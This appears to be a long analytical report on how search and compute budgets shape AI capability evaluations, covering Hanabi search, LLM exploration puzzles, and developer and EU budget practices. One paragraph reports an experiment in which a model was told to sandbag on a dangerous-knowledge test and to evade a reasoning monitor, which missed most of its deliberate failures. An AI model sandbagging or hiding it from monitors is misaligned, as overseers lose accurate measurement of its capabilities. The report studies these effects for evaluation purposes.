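The search starts from a blueprint, a policy the whole team has agreed on. In the simpler version, only one player searches. That player keeps a list of all the hands it could be holding. When a teammate moves, the searcher removes every hand that would have led the teammate to make a different move under the blueprint. On its own turn, the searcher samples hands from the list and simulates each legal action many times, with everyone following the blueprint afterward until the game ends. It then takes the action with the highest average final score.

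To save computation, the searcher stops simulating an action whose average is clearly below the best action's. It departs from the blueprint only if it expects to gain more than 0.05 points.

The scorer here is a simulation with exact rules and an exactly known partner, so its errors shrink as the number of simulations grows. The beam searches that got worse with width had no such assurance. Lerer and colleagues prove that their search can lower the expected score by at most

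2 · T · Δ · |A| / √N,

where T is the maximum number of turns, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per turn. For 60 turns, 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations, this comes to 600 points, far more than a team could lose. The guarantee therefore means little at realistic budgets, and the case for the search rests on the measured scores.

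Letting both players search is harder, because each relies on the blueprint to interpret the other's moves. When both SmartBot players searched independently, each assuming that the other followed the blueprint, the average score fell from 22.99 without search to 14.41 in one setting. The best setting reached 24.18, slightly below the 24.21 for a single searcher.

In the version that works, each player also repeats the partner's search for every set of cards the partner might be seeing. There can be nearly 10 million such sets, so the players agree on a cap and postpone the calculation until hints have reduced the number of sets to within that cap. A game took about 2 core-hours with one searcher, and about 90 with two searchers and a cap of 10,000 sets.

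### Scores and gaps with two players

SmartBot is a hand-coded program based on human players' conventions. Lerer and colleagues trained the DQN player themselves with reinforcement learning. SAD was the best learned player at the time. The table gives average scores, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Player | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-coded) | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
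| DQN (learned) | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD (learned) | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

The learned players start ahead, and SmartBot gains the most from search. With one searcher, SmartBot already beats SAD without search. These are the gaps on several scales:

| Comparison | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's lead over SmartBot, average score | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
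| SAD's lead over SmartBot, average score | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| SAD's lead in perfect games, percentage points | 26.5 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| SAD's lead in log-odds of a perfect game | 1.11 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Points SmartBot loses for each point SAD loses | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

With both players searching, the difference between DQN and SmartBot is too small to distinguish from noise.

Here the gap in points, the gap in log-odds and the ratio of failure rates all shrank. A ceiling alone would have produced a different pattern, as in the example with repeated attempts, where the gap in points shrank but the other two grew. With one searcher, SmartBot recovered 61% of the points it had been losing and SAD recovered 49%. This is likely because simulation catches the same kinds of bad move whichever policy proposes them, and SmartBot proposes more.

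That calculation treats 25 as the highest possible average, but some shuffles of the deck make a perfect score impossible, and nobody knows the maximum average. If it were 24.7, SmartBot's shortfall from that maximum would be about 2.8 times SAD's without search, 2.9 times with one player searching and 2.7 times with two. Search would then have reduced both policies' shortfalls by about the same proportion, and the narrowing of the gap in average score would be mostly a ceiling effect.

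Lerer and colleagues also trained a neural network, CloneBot, to imitate SmartBot with one searcher. CloneBot scored 23.32 without any search during play, keeping about a quarter of the 1.22 points that search had added to SmartBot. Adding search to CloneBot raised its score to 24.37, compared with 24.21 for SmartBot with search. A learned policy tested without search may therefore already have some of the benefit of search from its training.

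### More players and a different program

Lerer and colleagues compared SAD with WTFWThat in games with more than two players. WTFWThat is a hand-coded program in which each hint encodes instructions for all the other players at once. One player searched in every case.

| Number of players | WTFWThat, without and with search | SAD, without and with search | Gap without search | Gap with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
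| 2 | 19.45, 22.78 | 24.08, 24.53 | 4.63 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 24.20, 24.83 | 23.99, 24.61 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 24.83, 24.96 | 23.81, 24.49 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 24.89, 24.94 | 23.01, 23.91 | 1.88 | 1.03 |

With three players, search did not narrow the gap in average score. SAD's share of perfect games was about 1 percentage point higher than WTFWThat's without search but 11 points lower with it, because search raised WTFWThat's share from 49.1% to 85.9%.

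Whether search narrows the four-player gap depends on how the gap is measured. The gap in average score fell by half, but WTFWThat was already almost at the maximum score. For each point WTFWThat lost, SAD lost 7 without search and about 13 with it. Even with two players, where the gap in average score narrowed from 4.63 to 1.75, the gap in the share of perfect games widened from 56 to 61 percentage points.

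Later work on Hanabi gives further reason to think the ceiling matters. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) introduced a search that adjusts the policy itself during play. Search added less in the ordinary two-player game, probably because the blueprint was already extremely strong. On a harder variant, the new method did significantly better than the search by Lerer and colleagues. The two searches would have looked nearly equivalent if they had been compared only on the ordinary game.

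*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) includes a table of best scores in which a learned policy with search ranks first in two-player games, at 24.62, and the hand-coded WTFWThat with search ranks first in games with three to five players. The choice of policy therefore still mattered when search was added.

The method also improves other kinds of policies. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a variant greatly raised the scores of a policy trained to imitate human players. But the method looks only one move ahead, and according to *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), it fails in some cases even in small games.

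Additional computation brought diminishing returns. Adding the first searcher improved SmartBot's score by 1.22. Raising the cap on the partner's possible views from 0 to 10,000 then improved it only from 24.21 to 24.48 and took about 1,000 times as many simulations.

### Language models against a few lines of code

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared language models with very short hand-coded programs on three puzzles. Every policy got the same interaction budget (number of queries to the puzzle). The score was the best value found divided by the best possible value.

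In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. Each query reveals the height at one point. The main test has seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. The tallest low hill is a quarter as tall as the peak, so an agent that finds only that hill scores about 0.25. The program uses 80% of its queries on random points spread evenly over the interval, and the rest near the best point so far.

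In TreeSearch, the agent uncovers the values of a tree's nodes one at a time and can query only neighbours of nodes it has already uncovered. The root leads to six gateways, each of which opens into five separate chains. Three gateways are traps, where values start higher but soon almost stop rising. Behind the other three, values start lower but rise by 4 at every step. The program picks its next node at random, favouring nodes whose parent has a high value.

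In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these conditions are identical and require four particular switches to be set correctly. A random guess meets them one time in 16, and changing the other switches gives no clue about them. The program guesses at random for half its budget and then changes one switch at a time in its best guess.

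The table gives scores at the smallest and largest budgets in the main test.

| Policy | HillSearch, 36 and 48 queries | TreeSearch, 36 and 60 queries | MaxSatSearch, 36 and 48 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.38, 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85, 0.77 | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85, 0.72 | 0.58, 0.77 | 0.68, 0.78 |
| Short program | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.77, 0.84 |

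The hand-coded programs won throughout and didn't need careful tuning to do so. With 48 queries, purely random guesses beat all the language models on MaxSatSearch, and evenly spread random points beat them all on HillSearch. On HillSearch, Qwen2.5-7B typically spread its first few queries widely and used most of the others close to a low hill. On TreeSearch, it usually followed any chain it entered to the end.

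JafariRaviz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini at a range of budgets and concluded that the gap grows with the budget. GPT-5's scores are less consistent. Its gap to the program widened on HillSearch, from 0.09 to 0.25, but narrowed on TreeSearch, from 0.36 to 0.20, and hardly changed on MaxSatSearch. With about 50 runs per score, the HillSearch change could be chance. The gap may have narrowed on TreeSearch because an agent with 60 queries can exhaust a trap chain, which takes about 40, and have enough left to try another gateway.

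These models are also a poor guide to current ones. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. Medium reasoning helped GPT-5 nano on HillSearch but lowered GPT-5 mini's scores on all three puzzles, so it is not clear that more reasoning would help. However, *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* reports that leading models chose informative actions with near-optimal efficiency when the hidden reward was simple, and that recent and reasoning models did especially well.

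### Why parallel runs helped despite a proof that they cannot

JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the same total of 48 queries among two, three or four independent runs and kept the best result. With four runs, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.33 to 0.66 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.96 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.63 on MaxSatSearch. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 on TreeSearch but hardly changed on the other two.

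This is consistent with the paper's theorem that splitting a budget brings no gain on these puzzles, although the two seem to conflict. The theorem shows only that the best possible single run is at least as good as any set of parallel runs, because one long run could make all of their queries in sequence and find the same best value. The models' single runs were far from the best possible.

In TreeSearch, an agent could query all six gateways and one node beyond each, using 12 queries. According to the instructions, neighbouring values differ by at most 4, so a rise of 4 marks a good chain. Ten more queries along that chain reach the highest value in the tree. This strategy can therefore succeed every time in a single run of 22 queries, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.71 with 48 queries.

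Its scores look more like those of a much cruder rule, which enters one gateway at random and follows one chain until the chain or the budget ends:

| Runs and queries per run | Expected score of the crude rule | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 48 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 2 runs of 24 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 3 runs of 16 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 4 runs of 12 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Under this rule, half of all runs enter a trap, but the chance that four runs all do so is only one in 16. Restarting therefore makes up for the model's failure to leave a bad chain, if each run is long enough. A good chain is 12 nodes long, so a run needs at least 12 queries to reach its end. When 36 queries were split among four runs, each got only 9, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71, the same as with a single run. AISI found the same limit when it split token budgets on long software tasks.

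JafariRaviz and colleagues also give a general condition. Let q(x) be the probability of success with budget x. Splitting the budget among p runs helps if

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x).

They assume that the success rate with a budget of x queries is q(x) = c · x^α, with α between 0 and 1, so each extra query adds less than the one before. Splitting the budget between runs then helps when success is unlikely and hurts when it is likely. With α = 0.5, halving the budget multiplies the success rate by about 0.71. If one long run has a 30% chance of success, each half-length run has a 21% chance, and the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 38%. If the long run has a 90% chance, two short ones reach only 87%. The assumption fails for tasks with a minimum length, such as a chain of 12 nodes.

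### Summaries that contain advice

In another test, the scaffold periodically replaced Qwen2.5-7B's history of queries with a summary. With 48 queries in total, these were the scores:

| Summaries per run | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

JafariRaviz and colleagues point out that the summaries add no new information about the puzzle, but the summaries do add guidance. The HillSearch summary lists the unexplored stretches of the interval and includes a question about whether the previous agent got stuck on a low hill. The TreeSearch summary includes a warning against blindly continuing the last path. A program calculated the unexplored stretches and people wrote the warning, so the prompt contained part of a hand-coded exploration strategy. The test does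 not show how much of the gain came from this advice and how much from the shorter history.

Both methods also helped Qwen2.5-7B on 50 random versions of each puzzle. Its HillSearch score rose from 0.23 to 0.37 with four parallel runs and to 0.36 with four summaries, but the program scored 0.75. Four parallel runs raised its TreeSearch score from 0.66 to 0.84, much closer to the program's 0.92.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models* (2025) measures agents against the best achievable return instead of a hand-coded program. It separates losses due to poor exploration from losses due to poor use of what the agent found. Most of the models explored too little, though larger ones did better. With this reference, evaluators don't have to decide how much search to give a program, but they can use it only when they know the optimal result.

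### Agents that can write or call the program

The models in *Failing to Explore* could only submit queries. An agent with a command line could write the short program itself and use it to choose the queries, so the gap on these puzzles may be weak evidence about agents with ordinary tools.

In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of producing short programs to control characters in 14 games, including chases, navigation and football. Enumeration, which used a laptop processor to generate short programs systematically and test them in the game, did better than a language-model coding agent that wrote and tested programs on its own. A combination, in which the coding agent wrote a program outline with gaps and called the enumerator to fill them, substantially outperformed both.

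Gumin and colleagues gave the enumerator a good deal of help by designing a compact language for these games and writing dozens of rules to exclude redundant or unhelpful programs. Still, an evaluator who tested only the coding agent would have underestimated what the same model could do with a search tool that takes little compute.

Comparisons of hand-coded and learned policies often give them very unequal search budgets. Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025) report in *PuzzleJAX* that simple tree search was surprisingly competitive with language models and reinforcement learning on a selection of puzzle games. The tree search could examine up to a million nodes per level, while a language model got ten runs of at most 100 moves. Examining a node takes far less computation than a model call, so this may be a sensible comparison of practical tools, but it doesn't show which policy is better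 with equal search.

### Which results support the claim that search narrows the gap

Whether search narrows the gap depends on who gets it, and the experiments differ on this:

| What the policies received | Experiment | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same search for both | Two-player Hanabi, SmartBot and the learned players | Narrowed |
| The same search for both | Three-player Hanabi, WTFWThat and SAD | Unchanged in average score, wider in perfect games |
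| Parallel runs or summaries for the language model only | *Failing to Explore* | Usually narrowed |
| More queries for both, with no added search procedure | *Failing to Explore* | Widened in some cases, narrowed in others |

Only the Hanabi experiments test whether search helps a weaker policy more than a stronger one. They support the claim for SmartBot and contradict it for three players. Scaffolds such as parallel runs and summaries can improve a language model's exploration, but JafariRaviz and colleagues did not give the programs parallel runs, so any improvement in the model would narrow the gap. The tests with more queries measure how well each policy uses a longer run, not the effect of adding search around it.

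All of these experiments used games or puzzles, so none directly measures the gap on a dangerous capability. A direct test would apply the same search to a model and a hand-coded program, on the same resettable tasks, at several budgets. The tasks would have to be hard enough that both success rates stay well below 100%, and the program would need some randomness or a choice of actions for the search to work on. If the program is a fixed script that always succeeds, the gap equals the model's failure rate and narrows whenever the model improves.

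## How developers and regulators set evaluation budgets

Developers mostly choose their own evaluation budgets, and their choices differ a lot. Wei and colleagues compiled some budgets from 2024 and 2025 to compare with their own capture-the-flag experiment. OpenAI reported results for o3 and o4-mini with 12 attempts per challenge, and Anthropic reported results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30 attempts. The UK and US government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 before its release allowed 10 attempts of up to 100 rounds each, and only they varied the number of rounds. None of the three tests let the model refine its prompt, rewrite its scaffold or train on its own successes.

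OpenAI calculated its pass@12 scores from 16 runs per challenge, so a single lucky run could greatly change a challenge's score. By the usual formula, a challenge solved in 1 of 16 runs has a pass@12 of 75%, and one solved in 2 runs has a pass@12 of 95%.

Evaluators can run a task many times without giving the model a larger search budget. *Cybench*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the company's results on 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards.) Anthropic ran each challenge 30 times for three earlier models and 10 times for Mythos Preview, but reported pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. The extra runs only made that average more precise. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any attempt, its pass@1 would be 10%, while its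 pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, would be 72%.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer set of cyber tests, whose budgets take several forms:

| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Information about tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 | 5, with progress combined | Results at several levels of reasoning effort |
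| ExploitGym | 869 | Not given | Success plotted against output tokens, up to an unstated cap |
| SRE-Bench | 262 | 1 and 4 | Total tokens over all four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | Not given | Not given |

ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress on each known software vulnerability. A point counts if the agent earns it in any of five attempts, and a complete success in one attempt earns all 16. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort, but this does not mean that it succeeds every time. A model that fails 40% of its attempts would still have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts on all 41 vulnerabilities. OpenAI also thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had seen some of the vulnerabilities in training.

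The ExploitGym results are closer to a budget sweep. OpenAI plots success against output tokens, so readers can see how quickly success rises and whether it is still rising at the cap. But they can't easily compare the curve with AISI's results, because McFadyen and colleagues also counted input tokens.

On SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks with four attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. OpenAI counts the tokens from all four attempts, including failed ones.

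OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that longer runs, among other things, might reveal more. This caveat matters little for its conclusion about cybersecurity, because OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework, and a larger budget could not have reversed that judgment.

The caveat matters much more when OpenAI concludes that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI judged Astra below Critical in biology partly because the model missed the thresholds on four tests. One of these tests involves predicting how well modified viral shells package genetic material. Astra scored 0.528 on it, against a threshold of 0.600. The test's description lists Astra's tools but doesn't state a limit on tokens or attempts, so readers can't judge whether a larger budget might have raised the score to the threshold.

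For some other biology tests, OpenAI does calculate an upper estimate by counting every refusal as a correct answer. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%. An upper estimate for search would be harder to calculate, because nobody knows in advance which failed runs would succeed with more tokens.

A safeguard test in the same system card is a clearer example of varying a search budget. An automated attacker makes up to n attempts to obtain harmful help from the model, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. OpenAI already plots the pass rate against n to show how well its safeguards work against a persistent attacker.

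### What the other developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers tested models released that year. These are the entries on search budgets for four of them:

| Developer and model | Cyber tests | AI-research tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits | None listed |
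| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts on CTF challenges and cyber ranges | Several runs per task on SWE-bench and MLE-bench |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts | 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of 2 hours |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Google DeepMind's two settings for AI research each total about 32 hours, so the company appears to have compared many short runs with fewer long ones for the same total time, as METR did with RE-Bench. This comparison is more informative than an attempt count alone, but two settings are too few to show how results vary with run length.

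The comparison also found no mention of elicitation methods for xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These companies may have tested with large budgets without saying so, but outsiders cannot tell.

A developer may disclose a method without saying which tests it was used on. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported using extra training, scaffolds and prompts on GPT-5 "where relevant", but did not identify the tests.

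Anthropic's more recent cyber results have the same limitation as OpenAI's. According to *Section 3* of the online summary, Mythos Preview's performance was still rising with the token limit, so its results are a lower bound. The section also lists a failure on a cyber range that simulates industrial control systems. If more tokens were still helping on other tasks, that failure is weak evidence that the model could not complete the range with a larger budget.

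Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave "a 1M token limit" for one evaluation, but six days later the company changed this to "an unlimited token budget". The correction affects how readers should interpret failures, some of which might have been due to a limit of one million tokens. When there is no limit, the agent or its scaffold determines when a run ends, and readers need to know how many tokens the runs actually used.

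### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mentions compute at inference time. Its safety and security chapter is for developers whose models could pose risks on a very large scale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the code is optional because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing the rules.

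Appendix 3.2 of the code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of underestimating a model. Its examples include "adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools", where test-time compute means inference compute. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario, and they must also match the way they expect customers to use it.

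The two standards can lead to different budgets. A criminal with $100 may be able to afford much less search than a company that runs the same model for days. The code's examples for expected use cover scaffolds and tools but don't mention compute. Under its introductory principles, however, developers should consider "the computing resources available at inference time". A company that plans to sell agents that work for days would therefore find it hard to justify testing only short runs.

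Appendix 3.4 requires the evaluation team to have a compute budget that allows "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs". Parallel execution could mean giving an agent several attempts and keeping the best, or running many tasks at once to save time. The code gives no number of tokens or attempts, and neither appendix names a search method such as beam search or backtracking. The code does give a figure for staff time, suggesting at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

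The elicitation clause also covers models that deliberately underperform in tests, known as sandbagging. A larger search budget does little about this. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment does not show that it hides sandbagging in ordinary tests.

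The code does not apply its elicitation standard to the lighter tests it has developers run throughout a model's life. It also exempts a model from independent external testing if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a new model might match an old one at a small budget and clearly beat it at a large one. The elicitation standard does apply to the lightweight benchmarks, and the code asks for a safety margin for measurement errors. How well these safeguards work depends on the budget at which the developer compares the two models.

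Developers report their measures to the EU's AI Office, which has to respect commercial confidentiality. The office may therefore see budgets that the public does not.

### Risk thresholds in developers' own frameworks

A developer's framework usually defines the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted in the Astra system card, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

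Neither condition specifies compute, time or attempts. Read literally, the conditions could cover both a model that needs $50 to find and exploit a flaw and one that needs $5 million, although far fewer people could afford to misuse the second. Because the definition doesn't specify how much search is enough to show that a model is below the threshold, evaluators have to decide this themselves.

The promise to avoid underestimating capabilities that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes from one company leaves the same question open.

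### METR's budget rule

Under an example protocol by METR (2024), the compute allowed on each task should cost at least twice as much as paying a person to do it. Developers should calculate this cost as if the system avoids processing the same text repeatedly, which makes the budget cover longer trajectories.

This rule ties the budget to the length of the task. If an expert costs $100 an hour, a half-hour task gets at least $100 of compute and an eight-hour task gets at least $1,600. This is consistent with AISI's later finding that the number of tokens agents need rises almost in proportion to the time a task takes a human.

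For long tasks, METR's rule requires a much larger budget than even AISI has used. AISI's 32-step cyber range takes an expert about 20 hours, so the rule calls for at least $4,000 per attempt. AISI allowed 100 million tokens. No run of up to 50 million tokens in its earlier cyber tests cost more than $60, so 100 million would have cost at most about $120 at those prices. Token prices vary between models, but the difference is more than thirtyfold.

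The rest of the protocol separates improving the agent from measuring it. The team first adjusts the model's training, prompts and scaffold on development tasks. It can stop when it no longer expects that another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's results on the test tasks. This standard is demanding but depends on judgement, because the team has to predict what other people would achieve.

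The team runs the test tasks, which would take a human from a few minutes to several weeks. If a safety claim requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval still includes the threshold, the team can either rerun every task until the whole interval is below the threshold or treat the model as above the threshold. Repeating a test until it gives the desired answer makes false reassurance more likely, so the protocol requires a statistical correction.

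The protocol combines the results into a time horizon. It groups the tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the one before, and adds up the average success rates for all the levels. If the sum is L, the horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five levels and on none of the longer tasks. Then L, the sum of these success rates, is 3.34, and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. An increase of 0.5 in L doubles the horizon, so a larger search budget that raised success by 25 percentage points on each of two levels would double the measured horizon without any change to the model. METR thought that a score below one hour made catastrophic harm unlikely. For a weak model near that threshold, the choice of budget could determine whether it scores above or below one hour.

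Someone also reads the transcript of every run that scored below the maximum, to check that neither the task nor the scaffold caused the shortfall. This would have revealed several of the misleading plateaus in earlier experiments, such as those where agents stopped with most of their tool calls unused.

### AISI's checklist

In July 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described a checklist that the institute uses for all its main subjects, including cyber attacks and criminal misuse. Researchers first choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. Then they vary the prompts, tools or scaffold and measure the improvement over the baseline. They may also have the model write several answers and pick the best, or have copies of it criticise each other.

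The researchers look for major failures and fix them, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They keep the data they use to improve the agent separate from the final test data, as METR does. They also record techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

In its description of the checklist, AISI doesn't specify the size of the search budget or a numerical rule for when to stop. It advises researchers to consider what different attackers could do, including whether they could afford compute-intensive methods. Tests that model a lone criminal and a well-funded group could therefore follow the same procedure with different budgets.

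More recent official guidance largely leaves the matter to other documents. A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes tests of agents from its scope, though it notes that many of its recommendations apply to them. For scaffolds and other problems specific to agents, it refers readers to guidance from the American standards agency NIST, two research papers and METR's 2024 protocol. METR called that protocol version 0.1 and acknowledged that it had many problems.

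### What an outside reader can work out

If a report gives success rates for two different numbers of attempts, a reader can estimate how much the model's chances vary between tasks, and so how much further attempts might help. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved 68.7% of SRE-Bench tasks with four attempts. If every task were equally hard for it, its success rate with one attempt would be about 25%, because 1 − 0.75⁴ is roughly 68%. Any difference in difficulty between tasks would make the single-attempt rate higher, so a reader can estimate the variation by comparing the reported rate with 25%. A single pass@12 score does not allow this estimate. The number of successes and runs on each task would show the variation directly.

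Readers also need to know why failed runs ended. A larger budget might have helped an agent that ran out of tokens, but one that refused, gave up or kept repeating itself would have needed a different setup. McFadyen and colleagues published the share of runs that used up their budget, but the descriptions of Astra's main cyber benchmarks don't include that figure. Without it, readers can see that a curve has flattened but can't tell whether the model or its scaffold is responsible.

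## Arguments for and against sweeping search budgets

A developer that explained why every failed run ended would still have to choose which search budgets to test. Researchers disagree about the choice partly because some want to know how far a model could get with more search, while others want to know what a likely attacker would achieve with the model.

AISI's hypothetical model from the first section helps compare their positions. It succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points. If its tokens cost $0.20 per million, roughly what AISI paid in its cyber tests, a run of 50 million tokens costs $10.

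### Publishing the whole curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results over a range of budgets. Readers can't tell whether a single score is close to the best a model can do or far below it. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound. Results at small budgets show what people with little money could do, and results at large budgets show what a well-funded group could do. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend comparing old and new models over the same wide range, since newer models often outperform older ones only at large budgets.

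In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (2026), Cerruti applies the argument to attackers. A model that looks safe in a small test may become unsafe when someone generates many versions of a prompt or uses other models to improve an attack. Cerruti therefore wants every safety claim to include the conditions under which it holds, including the attacker's effort. In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown also calls for performance curves, and for developers' risk frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

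The most practical objection is cost. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), rising compute costs are putting financial pressure on evaluators, and some testers get far less time with a model before release than they used to.

Cost is a stronger objection to large budgets than to testing at a range of budgets. Once evaluators have paid for long runs, they can use those same runs to get results for smaller budgets. Even separate runs at every budget would less than double the cost if each budget is half the next one up. With limits of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 million tokens, one run at each limit uses at most 127 million tokens, compared with 64 million for the longest run alone. Time is harder to save, because each step of a run depends on the one before, so extra hardware can't run the steps in parallel. Testers with only a few days may have to accept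 a lower maximum budget and say so.

Estimating performance at small budgets from long runs assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under the smaller limit, which is doubtful if the scaffold shows the agent its remaining budget. This method also cannot show the effect of beam width, which needs separate runs.

A second objection is that a sweep produces a curve, but a release decision is yes or no. Someone has to pick a point on the curve to compare with the threshold, and a developer could pick a convenient one after seeing the results. Developers can avoid this by fixing the point in advance or by writing the budget into the threshold, for example "30% success for $10 per attempt". The hypothetical model only just reaches that level. A later model that did equally well with a quarter of the tokens would reach it for $2.50, and its developer would have to treat it as more dangerous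 even if it scored the same at 50 million tokens.

### Choosing the budget from the threat

In its 2025 paper on its approach to AI safety, Google DeepMind calls for an elicitation effort comparable to that of a motivated bad actor. Wei and colleagues at Princeton set the effort of an attacker with little money at 8 GPU-hours, for less than $36. On this view, evaluators should measure what the people they worry about could do, and results at budgets far beyond those people's means are a distraction. A fixed budget also keeps tests affordable and gives decision-makers one number.

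The difficulty is that attackers differ enormously in what they would spend. Suppose a successful attack is worth V dollars to someone, and each doubling of the budget adds s to the chance of success. Spending more on an attempt pays off as long as an extra dollar adds more than a dollar to the expected return. It stops paying off at a budget of

b* = s · V / ln 2.

For the hypothetical model, s is 0.054, so b* is about 8% of V. An attacker who expects to gain $1,000 should spend about $78 on a single attempt, nearly eight times the cost of a run with 50 million tokens. An attacker who expects to gain $10,000 should spend about $780. The calculation assumes that success keeps rising at the same rate, and it leaves out retries and the risk of getting caught. Even so, "a motivated bad actor" is too vague to determine a budget, because budgets may differ a thousandfold if the possible gains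 do.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives another reason to expect high spending per task. A company serving millions of customers has to keep each answer cheap, but someone who has stolen a model to get information about biological weapons may need it for only a few tasks and can spend heavily on each. At that level of spending, more models are good enough for that person's purpose.

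Prices also fall. In an earlier version of the report, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold a year. If the cost of running a model fell equally fast, a fixed sum would buy 25 times as many tokens after 2.3 years. The hypothetical model, unchanged, would then go from 5% to 30% for the same $0.40. This matters most for models with openly published weights, because the developer can't withdraw them when the test result goes out of date.

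Evaluators can answer both points by describing several attackers, giving each a budget in dollars, and converting the budgets into tokens again whenever prices change. They would then need results at several token budgets, including larger ones than today's attackers can afford, so in practice they would be running a sweep and marking the attackers' budgets on it.

### Eliciting as much as possible and adding a margin

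In a safety case, a developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause a certain harm, even without safeguards. The developer first identifies tasks that anyone causing the harm would have to complete, and builds test tasks that are no harder than the real ones. Evaluators then elicit the model's abilities as strongly as they can, and the model must still fail. Finally, the developer allows a margin for improvements that other people might make before the next test.

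The search budget affects both how well an evaluation elicits an agent's capabilities and how large the safety margin needs to be. If the evaluators' budget was too small, the agent's failures are little evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. If attackers can later use ten times as much search, the margin has to cover the difference.

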